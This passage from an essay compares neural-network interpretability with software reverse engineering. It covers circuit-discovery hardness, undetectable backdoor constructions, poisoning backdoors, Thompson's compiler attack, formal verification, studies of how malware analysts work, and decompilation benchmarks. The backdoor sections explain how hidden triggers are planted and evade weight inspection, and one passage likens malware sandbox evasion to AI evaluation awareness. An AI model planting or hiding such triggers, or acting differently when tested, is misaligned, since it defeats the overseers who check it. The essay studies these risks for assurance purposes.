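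The difficulty arises because a network can encode logical rules. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are switches with the value 0 or 1, and a rule requires "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The sum *s* = *a* + *b* + (1 − *c*) counts how many parts of the rule hold, and 1 − ReLU(1 − *s*) is 1 if at least one part holds and 0 otherwise. A network can contain a thousand such rules and add up the results. Determining whether its output can reach 1,000 then means determining whether some setting of the switches satisfies all the rules at once, which is an NP-complete problem.

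Interpretability researchers usually want to know which neurons are responsible for a behaviour, which can also be hard to determine. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied sufficient circuits, sets of neurons that still produce the network's output after the rest is removed. They proved that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. One proof converts a diagram of who knows whom into a network. The network has a sufficient circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons exactly when the diagram contains *k* people who all know each other. For four people, that is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons. Finding such groups in a large diagram is a well-known hard problem, so finding the circuit is also hard.

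A longer paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), covers many more questions, including these:

| Question | For particular inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | NP-complete | Harder still |
| Is there a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
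| Does the output survive the loss of any few neurons from a given list? | Hard, but feasible if the list is short | Hard, but feasible if the list is short and the network has few inputs |
| Which neurons respond to one set of examples and not to another? | Easy | Unknown |
| Can we find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot do without? | Easy | Unknown |

The first two questions remain hard even if the network is shallow or a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable. The last question is easy because a researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and that circuit needs the neuron whose removal caused the change. It may still contain many neurons it does not need.

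Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. One popular algorithm removes a component whenever doing so has little effect on behaviour. It is good at finding circuits that match the network on a few inputs, but it runs quickly, so it probably doesn't solve the harder problem of matching the network on every input. A circuit found this way may work on every test example and fail elsewhere.

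These results weaken the argument, used by Potts and by Kästner and Crook, that networks should be easier to understand than brains because researchers can see and change everything inside them. Complete access makes each experiment easier but doesn't reduce the number that a hard question may need. However, the proofs are about the networks that are hardest to analyse, and training doesn't normally produce networks that encode puzzles about who knows whom. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes them easier to analyse, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also suggest translating questions about particular inputs into puzzles like the one with switches, because programs that solve such puzzles often do well in practice. Reluplex itself verified properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300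 ReLUs each.

### When the model keeps writing

A language model runs once to produce each token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and runs again. If nothing limits the length, it might never stop. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved in 2019 that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can imitate any computer program if it has unlimited steps and unlimited numerical precision. Under those conditions, the limits on analysing programs apply to transformers too, and no procedure can always tell whether a model will ever write a particular sentence.

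Real models have limited precision, and companies normally limit the length of their output, so every run ends. Even without a length limit, a model that takes only the last 1,000 tokens as input, has a vocabulary of 50,000 and always picks the most likely token must eventually repeat itself, because there are only 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹) possible inputs. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to such a model, or to a laptop, which also has finite memory. In practice this doesn't help, because there are far too many possibilities to check. The theorem matters more for a model that can save files and run programs it has written, because predicting what the model will do may require predicting what its programs will do.

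### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The hard networks in these proofs are hard by design, and an attacker could design one too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The bank tests the network on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, which lets it alter a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two ways to build such a backdoor, with different guarantees:

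| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks? | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights |
| What must be true? | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) or hidden patterns in random data are hard |
| Observer who can only try inputs | Cannot tell that the backdoor exists | Cannot tell that the backdoor exists |
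| Observer who has the weights | May notice it, but cannot find an input that triggers it | Cannot tell that the backdoor exists |
| Observer who has seen triggering inputs | Still cannot make a new one | Can trigger it on any input |

"Cannot" here means that no method can succeed in a reasonable time unless the assumption in the second row is false.

The signature backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a part to the network that checks whether some digits of the input are a valid signature of the rest and, if they are, sets the output. Someone who studies the weights might well recognise this part, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it, but would know only that some inputs trigger the backdoor, not which ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the attacker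 can arrange the weights so that gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

In the random-feature backdoor, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. In the main example, the hidden neurons apply a cosine, a function that repeats at regular intervals, to weighted sums of the inputs. Their weights look like ordinary random numbers, but they cluster around evenly spaced values when measured along one secret direction. If the attacker shifts an input along that direction by the right amount, every cosine moves half a cycle and changes sign, which flips the network's decision. Telling these weights from untampered ones without knowing the direction is as hard as problems that some modern encryption relies on.

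This second result is more worrying for interpretability, because complete access to the weights and training data doesn't help detect the backdoor. But it covers only very simple networks. In a language model, gradient descent later changes all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this kind of backdoor could survive that. Their results also apply only to backdoors that an attacker plants deliberately, and provide little evidence about bad behaviour that arises by accident in training.

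Whether a backdoor can be hidden also depends on how the attacker installs it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only poison the training data, by adding examples that pair triggered inputs with the attacker's chosen response. It shows that these attackers cannot install a rule for recognising triggers and also hide it in the cryptographic sense. If the model can learn the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model won't learn it either.

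Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the theorem. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together, and when the secret was a cryptographically hard key, both did no better than chance. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and someone checking a new model may have none. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor, which practical backdoor scanners try to do. The theorem does not cover an attacker who can write the weights directly.

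### Thompson's compiler and Yona's extension

Programmers can inspect all of their source code and still miss a backdoor, as Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Itay Yona, the reverse engineer whom Nanda interviewed, retells the attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*. Anyone who reads a login program's source code might find a backdoor there, so an attacker can instead change the compiler to add the backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. That change is still visible in the compiler's own source code, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognise when it is compiling a new compiler and insert both changes into it. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source code, and the backdoor will survive in each new binary.

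Yona points out that the backdoor remains in the machine instructions, where a skilled reverse engineer can find it unless the infected compiler has also tampered with the disassembler. The attacker also has to make the compiler recognise login programs and other compilers. Cohen suggested writing new versions so different from the originals that the infected compiler could not recognise them in the time it has, in which case the difficulty of judging equivalence helps the defender.

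Yona adds that a network's weights are also code that nobody wrote, and that anyone able to change them could insert a backdoor. Yona concludes that some risk will remain until people can fully reverse engineer networks and control what they do. The comparison is fair, but the two dangers have different remedies. Someone can find Thompson's backdoor by reading the binary, even though the source code doesn't show it. A network has only the equivalent of the binary, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some simple networks even a perfect reader would not find a backdoor.

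Checking how the weights were produced may then help more than studying them. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss making the outside company prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. That would rule out the random-feature backdoor without anyone having to understand the network, but it helps less when a bank relies on the company to choose the training program.

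### Proofs about particular programs

People can prove properties of individual programs despite these theorems. Rice's theorem rules out a method that succeeds on every program, but someone who wants to show that a particular program is safe can look for a proof, and rewrite the program if they can't find one. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the proof.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the delivery function never returns less than 3. The attempt fails because the processor stores the result in 64 bits, so an order of 5 × 10¹⁸ large boxes makes the total overflow and the function returns a negative number. If the statement is limited to orders of at most a billion boxes of each size, the total always lies between 3 and 3,000,000,003. The statement can then be proved for about 10¹⁸ possible orders without testing any of them.

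Proofs about real software used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change this, because a language model's nonsense does no harm if a proof checker rejects it.

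Within a year this had largely happened. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude worked on the compiled code, and the proofs ran to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They show that 239 test programs will finish without a crash, memory error or failed check on any input under 64 megabytes, given a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, as the Russian-language news site OpenNET reported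 in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Proofs about binaries partly answer Thompson, because they don't require trusting the compiler. Leip (2026) gives this as one reason for working on binaries in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. People still have to trust the proof checker, the model of the processor and the specification, which states exactly what the program should do. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model that people have to trust.

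This partly supports the claim about practical assurance. Hardly anyone will ever read 180 million lines of proof, so people can now rely on a program without understanding it in detail. But the method differs from what malware analysts do, and it requires a specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification is now the difficult step because proofs have become easier to produce, and a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

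### What would one prove about a language model?

The project didn't have to define failure for the 123 libraries, because programmers had already written tests that feed each library unusual inputs and check for crashes. The project turned those tests into specifications. The closest equivalent for a language model would be a proof that every pass ends and produces a valid token, which is easy to show but doesn't establish whether the model is safe.

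Correct behaviour was easier to specify for the aircraft networks because their few inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed. Engineers could write a rule for which advice the network should give when another aircraft is far away and much slower. A language model's input is text, and nobody has a formula for "gives dangerous advice" or "deceives the user". A developer could train a second network to flag unacceptable outputs and try to prove that the model never produces one it would flag. Even if the computation were manageable, the proof would be only as reliable as the second network, which has no specification of its own.

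Another option is to specify a narrow task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. Trying every list would have given the exact accuracy but taken a lot of computation. Shorter proofs needed some account of how the network worked, and more faithful accounts let them guarantee higher accuracy. Interpretability and proof could support each other here only because "the largest number" has an exact meaning.

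Developers could also prove something about the software around the model without specifying the model itself. Cohen concluded in 1987 that isolation was then the only provably safe policy against viruses. A sandbox is an ordinary program, so developers could prove that it never lets a model open a network connection, whatever the weights compute. The proof would not cover what people do after reading the model's answers.

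## Interview and observation studies of reverse engineers

Malware doesn't come with a specification, so analysts can rarely prove anything about it. Yona gave one person's account of how experts reach conclusions without proof. Since 2019, several research groups have interviewed larger numbers of reverse engineers, watched them work, or recorded which parts of a program they looked at. The results mostly agree with Yona that experts try to understand only the parts they need. There is much less evidence on how often those experts are wrong.

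### Overview, scanning and experiment

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to choose an interesting program they had recently worked on and repeat the work while an interviewer watched. Eleven of them mainly looked for security flaws, four analysed malware and one did both. Sessions averaged 70 minutes, although the original work had taken between several hours and several weeks.

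The participants worked in three phases. In the first, an overview, 15 of the 16 listed the text strings in the program and the functions it calls from the operating system and standard libraries, and seven ran the program to see what it did. They then scanned the parts that looked promising for "beacons", recognisable patterns that suggest what a piece of code is for. Once they had a specific guess, they began focused experiments, and 13 of them ran the program under chosen conditions to see whether it behaved as expected. They took the results back to scanning and repeated the last two phases until they had what they wanted.

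One malware analyst found a function containing the names of several well-known websites. The code below them tried to connect to each site and returned a non-zero value if it succeeded. The analyst had seen this before and concluded that the malware was checking whether the computer was online. Another analyst thought that a program was using Blowfish, a published encryption method, so they downloaded an open-source version to run on a file of zeros and compare its output with the malware's. Two different encryption methods would practically never produce the same output on such a test, so a match would be strong evidence that the program used Blowfish, though the malware could still handle some other file differently.

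Reading code line by line was mostly a last resort. Nine participants did it, usually because the code was short or the program was hard to run, and Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way. One participant, reading a function in a card game, noticed that it filled a list with the numbers 0 to 51. They concluded that the list was a deck of cards, stopped reading, and went back to the code that called the function.

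Votipka and colleagues point out that a study like theirs can't establish how common or effective these habits are. The participants also chose their own examples and may have preferred programs they had managed to understand.

Some people do account for every instruction. In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) collected snapshots of more than 300 successful attempts at "perfect decompilation", in which a person writes source code that compiles to the same machine instructions as the original. They measure a person's understanding by how closely the instructions match, so they don't have to judge it from an interview. However, someone could reproduce the delivery function from its six bytes without learning that it involves boxes. Researchers also can't use this check on a trained network, because it never had source code.

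### What experts leave unread

Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, in *RE-Mind* (2022), measured what people read much more precisely. They built a website that looks like an ordinary disassembler but blurs everything except the basic block under the mouse. (A basic block is a run of instructions that the processor always carries out from start to finish.) On this site, 72 people spent about 272 hours in total on two small programs. Participants had to work out what would make each program print a success message. The first was a server that printed it when a third client connected, and the second printed it if a list of numbers was in order and had at least four entries. They could not run the programs or use a decompiler.

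| | 33 experts | 39 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both programs | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Blocks never looked at, out of 155 (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after one look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Visits to blocks, including repeats (average) | 1,368 | 4,326 |

Only 94 of the 155 blocks mattered for the solution. Experts saved some time by never opening irrelevant blocks, but they still looked at most of the code at least once. They seem to have saved more time by dismissing blocks quickly and not returning to them. In the second program, the five fastest experts opened between 60 and 80 percent of the blocks, and the five slowest between 80 and 100 percent. Larger programs probably leave more room for skipping, but Mantovani and colleagues didn't test any.

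Experts were less likely than novices to skim the whole program first. Thirty percent of the way through their sessions, only 36 percent of experts had seen 70 percent of the blocks, compared with 69 percent of novices. This doesn't really contradict Votipka and colleagues, whose participants usually got their overview from lists of strings and functions, and an overview is hardly necessary for a program this small.

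Experts were faster than novices partly because Mantovani and colleagues defined the two groups by speed. They set the cutoff at 172 minutes, the slowest time among people who said they often reverse engineer programs, and counted everyone faster as an expert and everyone slower as a novice. They also left out the 23 of 95 respondents who didn't complete both tests, so the results exclude anyone who dismissed an important block and then gave up. The remaining participants could tell they had skipped too much if they couldn't explain the success message, but a malware analyst who dismisses the wrong block may get no such warning.

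### The objective decides when to stop

Malware analysts rarely have a single puzzle to solve, so they need another way to decide when they have done enough. For *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professional analysts from 18 companies for about an hour each. The analysts had one to 15 years of experience. The researchers sorted the analysts into three tiers by the kinds of evidence each looks for. The simplest kind is a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its bytes, and the most demanding is an account of the attackers' techniques.

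| Tier | Analysts | Main objective | Evidence needed | Point at which they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Block malware | Hashes, internet addresses | They have something to put on a blocklist |
| 2 | 12 | Identify harmful behaviour (8), assign files to malware families (2), write reports (2) | Traces the malware leaves on a computer or network, sometimes the attackers' tools | They can recognise the behaviour again or list what the malware can do |
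| 3 | 7 | Track attackers' techniques | All of these, plus how the attackers combine them | They can explain the stages of an attack and relate it to other attacks |

(One analyst described too little of the job to fit into a tier.) Yong Wong and colleagues don't state a stopping rule, but the last column follows fairly directly from the evidence analysts in each tier need. A tier 1 analyst examining the false invoice, for instance, could stop after seeing which outside address it contacts. A tier 2 analyst would want to know what the second program does to the computer, so that a scanner could recognise other versions of it. A tier 3 analyst might work out how that program communicates with the attackers, then imitate it to see what they send next.

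The time analysts run samples in the sandbox varies in the same way. Fifteen run a sample for less than five minutes because they have many samples and limited equipment. Four in the upper two tiers tend to run samples for hours, and three in the top tier follow some malware for months.

Yong Wong and colleagues identified five common workflows, which 19 of the 21 analysts followed:

| Workflow | Analysts | How they work | What they produce |
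|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Extract text from programs; run suspicious documents | Blocklist |
| 2A | 8 | Mostly run the malware; read its code if it reveals too little | Signatures of its behaviour |
| 2B | 3 | Mostly read the code; run it if something remains hidden | Report or family label |
| 3A | 3 | Run each stage of an attack; read the code to find out what starts the next | Account of the attackers' techniques |
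| 3B | 4 | Run and read the malware, then imitate it to contact the attackers' servers | Account of how those techniques change |

Most of these analysts start by running the malware or skimming its text strings, and leave close reading until later. Votipka's participants generally read first, then ran the program to test a guess. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that malware authors often "pack" their programs, compressing or encrypting the code so that it becomes readable only when it runs. One analyst said it is much easier to let such a program decrypt itself than to work out the encryption. Anyone hoping to copy reverse engineers' method should therefore not expect a fixed order of steps.

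Workflow 2B leads most directly from a hash to a report. Pieced together from several interviews, it goes roughly like this:

1. The analyst calculates the file's hash and checks it against lists of known malware. A known file, or a close variant of one, gets low priority.
2. They note the type of file and extract its text strings, which may include internet addresses.
3. If the file is packed, they unpack it, often by letting it run until the real code appears in memory.
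4. They list the Windows functions that the code refers to and compare the list with those of known malware families.
5. They look for code that answers the customer's questions, such as whether the malware can record keystrokes, take screenshots or let an attacker in.
6. If part of the code remains unreadable, they run the file in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. One analyst did this with packed samples and could then see which family they belonged to.
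7. They write a report with the hashes, the addresses and the malware's capabilities.

The analyst can finish without knowing what most of the functions do, because the customer asked a limited set of questions. However, "yes, it takes screenshots" is much easier to justify than "no", which requires some reason to believe that no code in the file takes them.

### Malware that behaves differently under observation

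Ruling out a behaviour is hardest to justify when the malware may be hiding it. Some malware looks for signs of a sandbox and also checks the computer's language, time zone or files, doing nothing unless they fit its intended victim. Other malware depends on later stages that the attackers may not send for days.

For *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (2024), Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues asked 24 expert analysts at 15 companies which kind of evasion they found hardest to deal with. The researchers also reviewed 45 papers on countering evasion.

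| Kind of evasion | Analysts who found it hardest | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Code written to be hard to follow | 9 | 19 |
| Code that disassemblers misread | 6 | 2 |
| Code that interferes with debuggers | 3 | 7 |
| Detection of sandboxes | 2 | 19 |

Few experts put sandbox detection first, because when a sandbox fails they can use a real computer, make the simulated one look more like the victim's, or turn to the code. Fifteen of the 24 described letting the malware run until it stops, finding the check that stopped it, and using a debugger to get past that check. This is slow, and they may have to repeat it many times. But the check has to be somewhere in the code, and an expert who can read the code can usually find it. This explains why the same experts worry more about techniques that make code unreadable.

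Researchers who suspect evaluation awareness in an AI model are in a weaker position than malware analysts. They would first have to find out how the model represents being tested, and there may be no single place in the weights that corresponds to the check malware uses to detect analysis.

Not every analyst copes as well as these experts. Botacin (2024), in *What do malware analysts want from academia?*, surveyed 21 professionals and asked them to estimate how often they struggle with three tasks. Their average answers were:

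| Task | Samples for which they lack the skills | Samples for which they lack the time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the triggers of hidden behaviour | 45% | 56% |
| Unpacking | 32% | 26% |
| Making disguised code readable | 23% | 26% |

Individual answers ranged from no samples to nearly all of them. Even so, 13 of the 21 said they lack the skills for at least one of these tasks in more than half of their samples, and 17 said the same about time. Finding triggers was the worst task for both skills and time. This counts against the assurance claim, because discovering a backdoor in an AI model also requires finding a trigger.

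Botacin also asked how analysts check their results. None relied entirely on automatic tools, and none always stopped after a single run. But only five always ran a sample more than once, and only three always used more than one sandbox. Nineteen had manually inspected the code for hidden behaviour. Many had no established method for deciding when to investigate further, and relied on what Botacin calls their "feeling". An analyst's objective determines how much analysis is enough once some malicious behaviour has been observed, but it is much less help in deciding whether to try again after several runs in which nothing was found.

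### Working with a language model

Language models have begun to change this work. For *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues surveyed 153 people who had used one for reverse engineering, then ran an experiment with 24 novices and 24 experts. Each participant studied two programs, a server with its own communication protocol and an encrypted file manager, and could use a language model for only one of them, chosen at random. They could read disassembled and decompiled code but not run it. They had to explain in writing how someone could get at a secret file, and two researchers graded each explanation from 0 to 8.

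With a language model, novices earned about 0.07 points per minute instead of 0.04, which brought them roughly level with the experts. The experts hardly improved overall. They were more than twice as fast on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, such as a standard way of decoding text, but took at least three times as long on two functions that were specific to the program. The model seems to have left them more time for the unusual code.

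The model also misled some participants. Three reported a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an input overwrite neighbouring memory, in a program that didn't have one. The model had suggested it to all three, each in a different function, and they spent more than three times as long as average on those functions. Participants who more often asked the model to look for security flaws tended to score lower, although this may be partly because people who were already stuck were more likely to ask.

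Reverse engineers rename functions and variables as they work out what each one does, and participants who did more of this themselves tended to understand the program better. The number of names they took from the model had no such relationship with understanding, even though the model's names for well-known algorithms were correct more often than the human ones. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes the analyst commit to a guess, so an analyst who accepts a ready-made name may skip some of the thinking. The same might happen to interpretability researchers who let a language model label features.

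Participants used GPT-4o and other models from 2024 and 2025. Today's models are far more capable, so experts may well gain more from them. AI agents can also now do some of this work alone.

### How often analysts miss something

Basque and colleagues wrote the programs themselves and knew the right answers, so their experiment comes closest to measuring mistakes. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained at least one false statement about the program, ten written with a language model's help and ten without. Omissions seem to have been more common. Even on programs of fewer than 500 lines, self-described experts working without a model scored an average of 4.79 points out of 8, and novices 3.12. Some of the missed points may reflect participants stopping once they were satisfied, or not writing down everything they noticed.

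Nobody can calculate a similar figure from the interviews and surveys, because analysts can say which samples they struggled with but can't count hidden behaviour they never suspected. Yong Wong and colleagues mention an online game by Aonzo and others in which people used sandbox reports to classify unknown files as harmful or harmless. The players did better than two machine-learning systems and relied more on what the files had done when they ran. But a sandbox report shows only the behaviour that occurred in the sandbox, so the game doesn't test whether people can find behaviour that malware has hidden.

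None of these studies gave professionals their usual tools and a mixture of harmless programs and well-disguised malware, then measured how often they judged the malware harmless. That error rate matters most to anyone who wants to use analysts' methods to decide whether an AI model is safe to release. Companies act on analysts' conclusions every day, which suggests that the conclusions are useful but is weaker evidence that they are correct, because a company may never find out that a file it allowed was malicious.

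### The clues that make partial reading possible

Analysts can leave most of a program unread only because small clues let them guess what the unread parts do. The table lists the main clues and, where Votipka and colleagues report it, how many of their 16 participants used each one while scanning. Most of these clues are weaker or missing in a trained network.

| Foothold | Use to the analyst | Counterpart in a network |
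|---|---|---|
| System calls and other named functions (15) | Show where a program opens files, contacts other computers and so on | None in the weights, but other software may let a model use tools, and those requests are visible |
| Text strings (15) | Lead from an error message or web address to the code that uses it | Tokens, but only where text enters and leaves the model |
| Branches and loops (13) | Suggest a menu, a check or a search | Very little, because every input goes through the same operations |
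| Known constants (11) | Identify a standard algorithm | No standard values for individual weights |
| Compiler habits (8) | Show which instructions are routine and what type of value the code handles | A known arrangement of layers, but no rules about what training puts in them |
| Library code | Lets the analyst recognise whole functions and ignore them | Possibly patterns that recur in different networks |

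Reverse engineers save a lot of reading by recognizing library code. One participant skips any function that the rest of the program calls a hundred times, because it is probably something routine like an error check. Nanda's idea of scanning large networks for known patterns would save interpretability researchers similar work, but only if training repeatedly produces the same patterns.

System calls are especially important for practical assurance because they can provide evidence that a program doesn't do something. An ordinary Windows program can't send a file to another computer without the operating system's help. If an analyst finds no call to a network function and no sign that the program is hiding its calls, they have good reason to think the program stays offline. Hiding calls can itself look suspicious. One of Votipka's participants became interested in a program because it used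 a function that finds other functions at run time, which is common in disguised code.

An AI model that can send emails also has to send them through ordinary software, which can record every message. But if the model only answers questions, its harmful and harmless answers go through the same output channel, so researchers have no short list of calls to look for.

Experts also assume that the programmer was sensible, a shortcut that Yona described and that isn't available with neural networks. One participant can often tell when a decompiler has made a mistake, because the output looks strange and in programming "no one does anything all that odd".

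The three phases don't depend on compiled code. Interpretability researchers can survey a network's features, pick out a few that seem relevant, and test a guess by changing activations. The scanning phase would probably be the slowest, because it depends on recognising patterns. Reverse engineers learn to do this over years of seeing the same operating systems, compilers and libraries, but interpretability researchers still have to find out which patterns are worth learning.

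## Benchmark tests of decompiling software

Decompilation is easier to score than malware analysis, where nobody has measured how often analysts wrongly clear a harmful file. Anyone with the right compiler can recompile the recovered source code and compare the result with the original binary. Partly because of this check, AI systems became very good at decompilation in 2026.

### One function through a decompiler

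*Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) illustrates the process with a short C function that writes a whole number as the product of two factors as close together as possible, with the larger one first. The answer is 4 and 3 for 12, 5 and 2 for 10, and 7 and 1 for 7. A decompiler such as Ghidra has only the machine code to work from.

The decompiler first has to separate code from data. A binary's header gives the rough location of the instructions, but tables and padding can lie among them. Instructions on ordinary PC processors can also be anywhere from one to 15 bytes long, so starting at the wrong byte gives different instructions. The delivery function, for example, began with `48 8d 44 77 03`, and a decompiler that started at the fourth byte would read `77 03` as a conditional jump. Decompilers avoid most such mistakes by starting where the program starts and following every jump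 and call. This misses code that the program reaches only through an address it calculates while running. To find that code, the decompiler has to guess, for instance by searching for the bytes with which compilers usually begin a function.

The next step is disassembly. Once the starting point is right, this only requires looking up each instruction in the processor's manual.

The decompiler then splits the instructions into basic blocks and records which blocks can follow each one in a control-flow graph. The example has six blocks and omits instructions that don't affect the answer. As in the delivery function, the inputs arrive in `rdi` and `rsi`, and `esi` is the lower half of `rsi`.

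| Block | What the instructions do | Next block |
|---|---|---|
| A | Put 1 in `ecx`; compare `esi` with 1 | E if equal, otherwise B |
| B | Divide `esi` by `ecx`, with the result in `eax`; compare `eax` with `ecx` | D if `eax` is larger, otherwise C |
| C | Multiply `eax` by `ecx`, with the result in `edx`; compare `edx` with `esi` | F if equal, otherwise D |
| D | Add 1 to `ecx`; compare it with `esi` | E if equal, otherwise B |
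| E | Put 1 in `eax` | F |
| F | Write `ecx` to the memory address in `rdi`, and `eax` four bytes further on; return | None |

D can lead back to B, so the function contains a loop. Every jump in this function has a fixed destination. But a menu with many options often compiles to a jump whose destination comes from a table, and the decompiler may have to guess where the table ends.

Data-flow analysis traces each value from the instruction that writes it to the instructions that read it. The code reads `esi` and `rdi` before writing to them, so they must be inputs. Block C uses `edx` only for a comparison, so the decompiler can drop that register and put the multiplication in the condition. Functions conventionally return their result in `eax`, which holds the smaller factor when this function ends, but the six blocks don't show whether the function returns that number or just leaves it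 there. Ghidra correctly treats the function as returning nothing. In the library function that Dramko and colleagues studied, the decompiler made the wrong choice.

The remaining registers become variables, and some of their types are visible in the code. The values are 32 bits long and the code divides them with the instruction for numbers that can be negative, so `int` is a safe choice. Block F writes two of these numbers side by side in memory. They could be two entries in a list or two fields of a record. Both would compile to the same instructions, so choosing between them is another guess.

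Finally, the decompiler replaces the jumps with structured code such as `if` and `while`. Ghidra's output looks like this, with the variable names shortened:

```
void FUN_00101140(int *p, int n) {
    int y, x = 1;
    if (n != 1) {
        do {
            y = n / x;
            if (y <= x && y * x == n) goto done;
            x = x + 1;
        } while (n != x);
    }
    y = 1;
done:
    *p = x;
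    p[1] = y;
}
```

Ghidra's arithmetic is right, but its code uses a `goto` because block C jumps over block E. The programmer wrote a plain loop and named the function `createDimensions`. A system by Shypula and colleagues that adds a language model to Ghidra named the function `get_shape` and presented the two numbers as the columns and rows of an image. That interpretation is sensible, but nothing in these instructions relates to images.

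### Exact matches, equivalence and tests

An exact match means that the recovered source code compiles to the same bytes as the original. Burk and colleagues collected examples of this "perfect decompilation", which people who decompile games call matching decompilation. Identical programs behave identically on every input, so an exact match proves functional equivalence, even though no method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. But a correct decompilation may not match, perhaps because the compiler picked a different register or the person checking has the wrong compiler version.

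When the bytes differ, researchers usually run both versions on a set of test inputs. Passing the tests shows only that the versions agree on those inputs. LLM4Decompile, an earlier system based on a language model, produced a readable version of the factor function but left out the check that the two numbers multiply to the original number. Its version gives the right answer for 1, 4, 6, 9, 12 and 20, and would pass a test suite made of those numbers, but it returns 3 and 3 for 10.

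Decaf, a system built by Shypula and colleagues, uses recompilation to catch such mistakes. Ghidra decompiles a function, and a language model rewrites the result 32 times. Decaf compiles every version and selects one that matches the original bytes, if there is one. Otherwise, a second language model compares the disassembled versions with the original and picks the one most likely to be equivalent. The table gives results for optimised functions from open-source projects, with their names removed. The last column shows how much of the text would have to change to match the original source code.

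| Method | Exact match | Passes the tests | Difference from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 17.9% | 34.2% | 70.7% |
| Ghidra with missing declarations added | 40.8% | 80.3% | 70.7% |
| Idioms, an earlier neural decompiler | 19.1% | 26.0% | 62.2% |
| Decaf, one version | 38.0% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Decaf, best-ranked of 32 versions | 70.9% | 83.9% | 55.5% |

The improvement from 26.0 to 83.9 percent overstates Decaf's advantage over Ghidra. Ghidra's ordinary output usually fails to compile because it doesn't declare the functions and types it uses. With those declarations added, it passes the tests almost as often as Decaf. Decaf's main advantages are that its code is closer to what the programmer wrote and matches the original bytes more often. A single version from Decaf's language model is less reliable than Ghidra with declarations, but generating 32 versions and choosing between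 them adds about 25 percentage points.

Readable code can also be more useful to other tools. Shypula and colleagues took functions with known security flaws that an automatic scanner could find in the source code, then compiled and decompiled them. The scanner found 0.8 percent of those flaws in Ghidra's output and 14.3 percent in the output of one version of Decaf.

Exact matching also has a small flaw. Decaf's comparison has to ignore the bytes that will later hold the addresses of other functions, so code that calls the wrong function could in principle count as a match.

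### Whole programs

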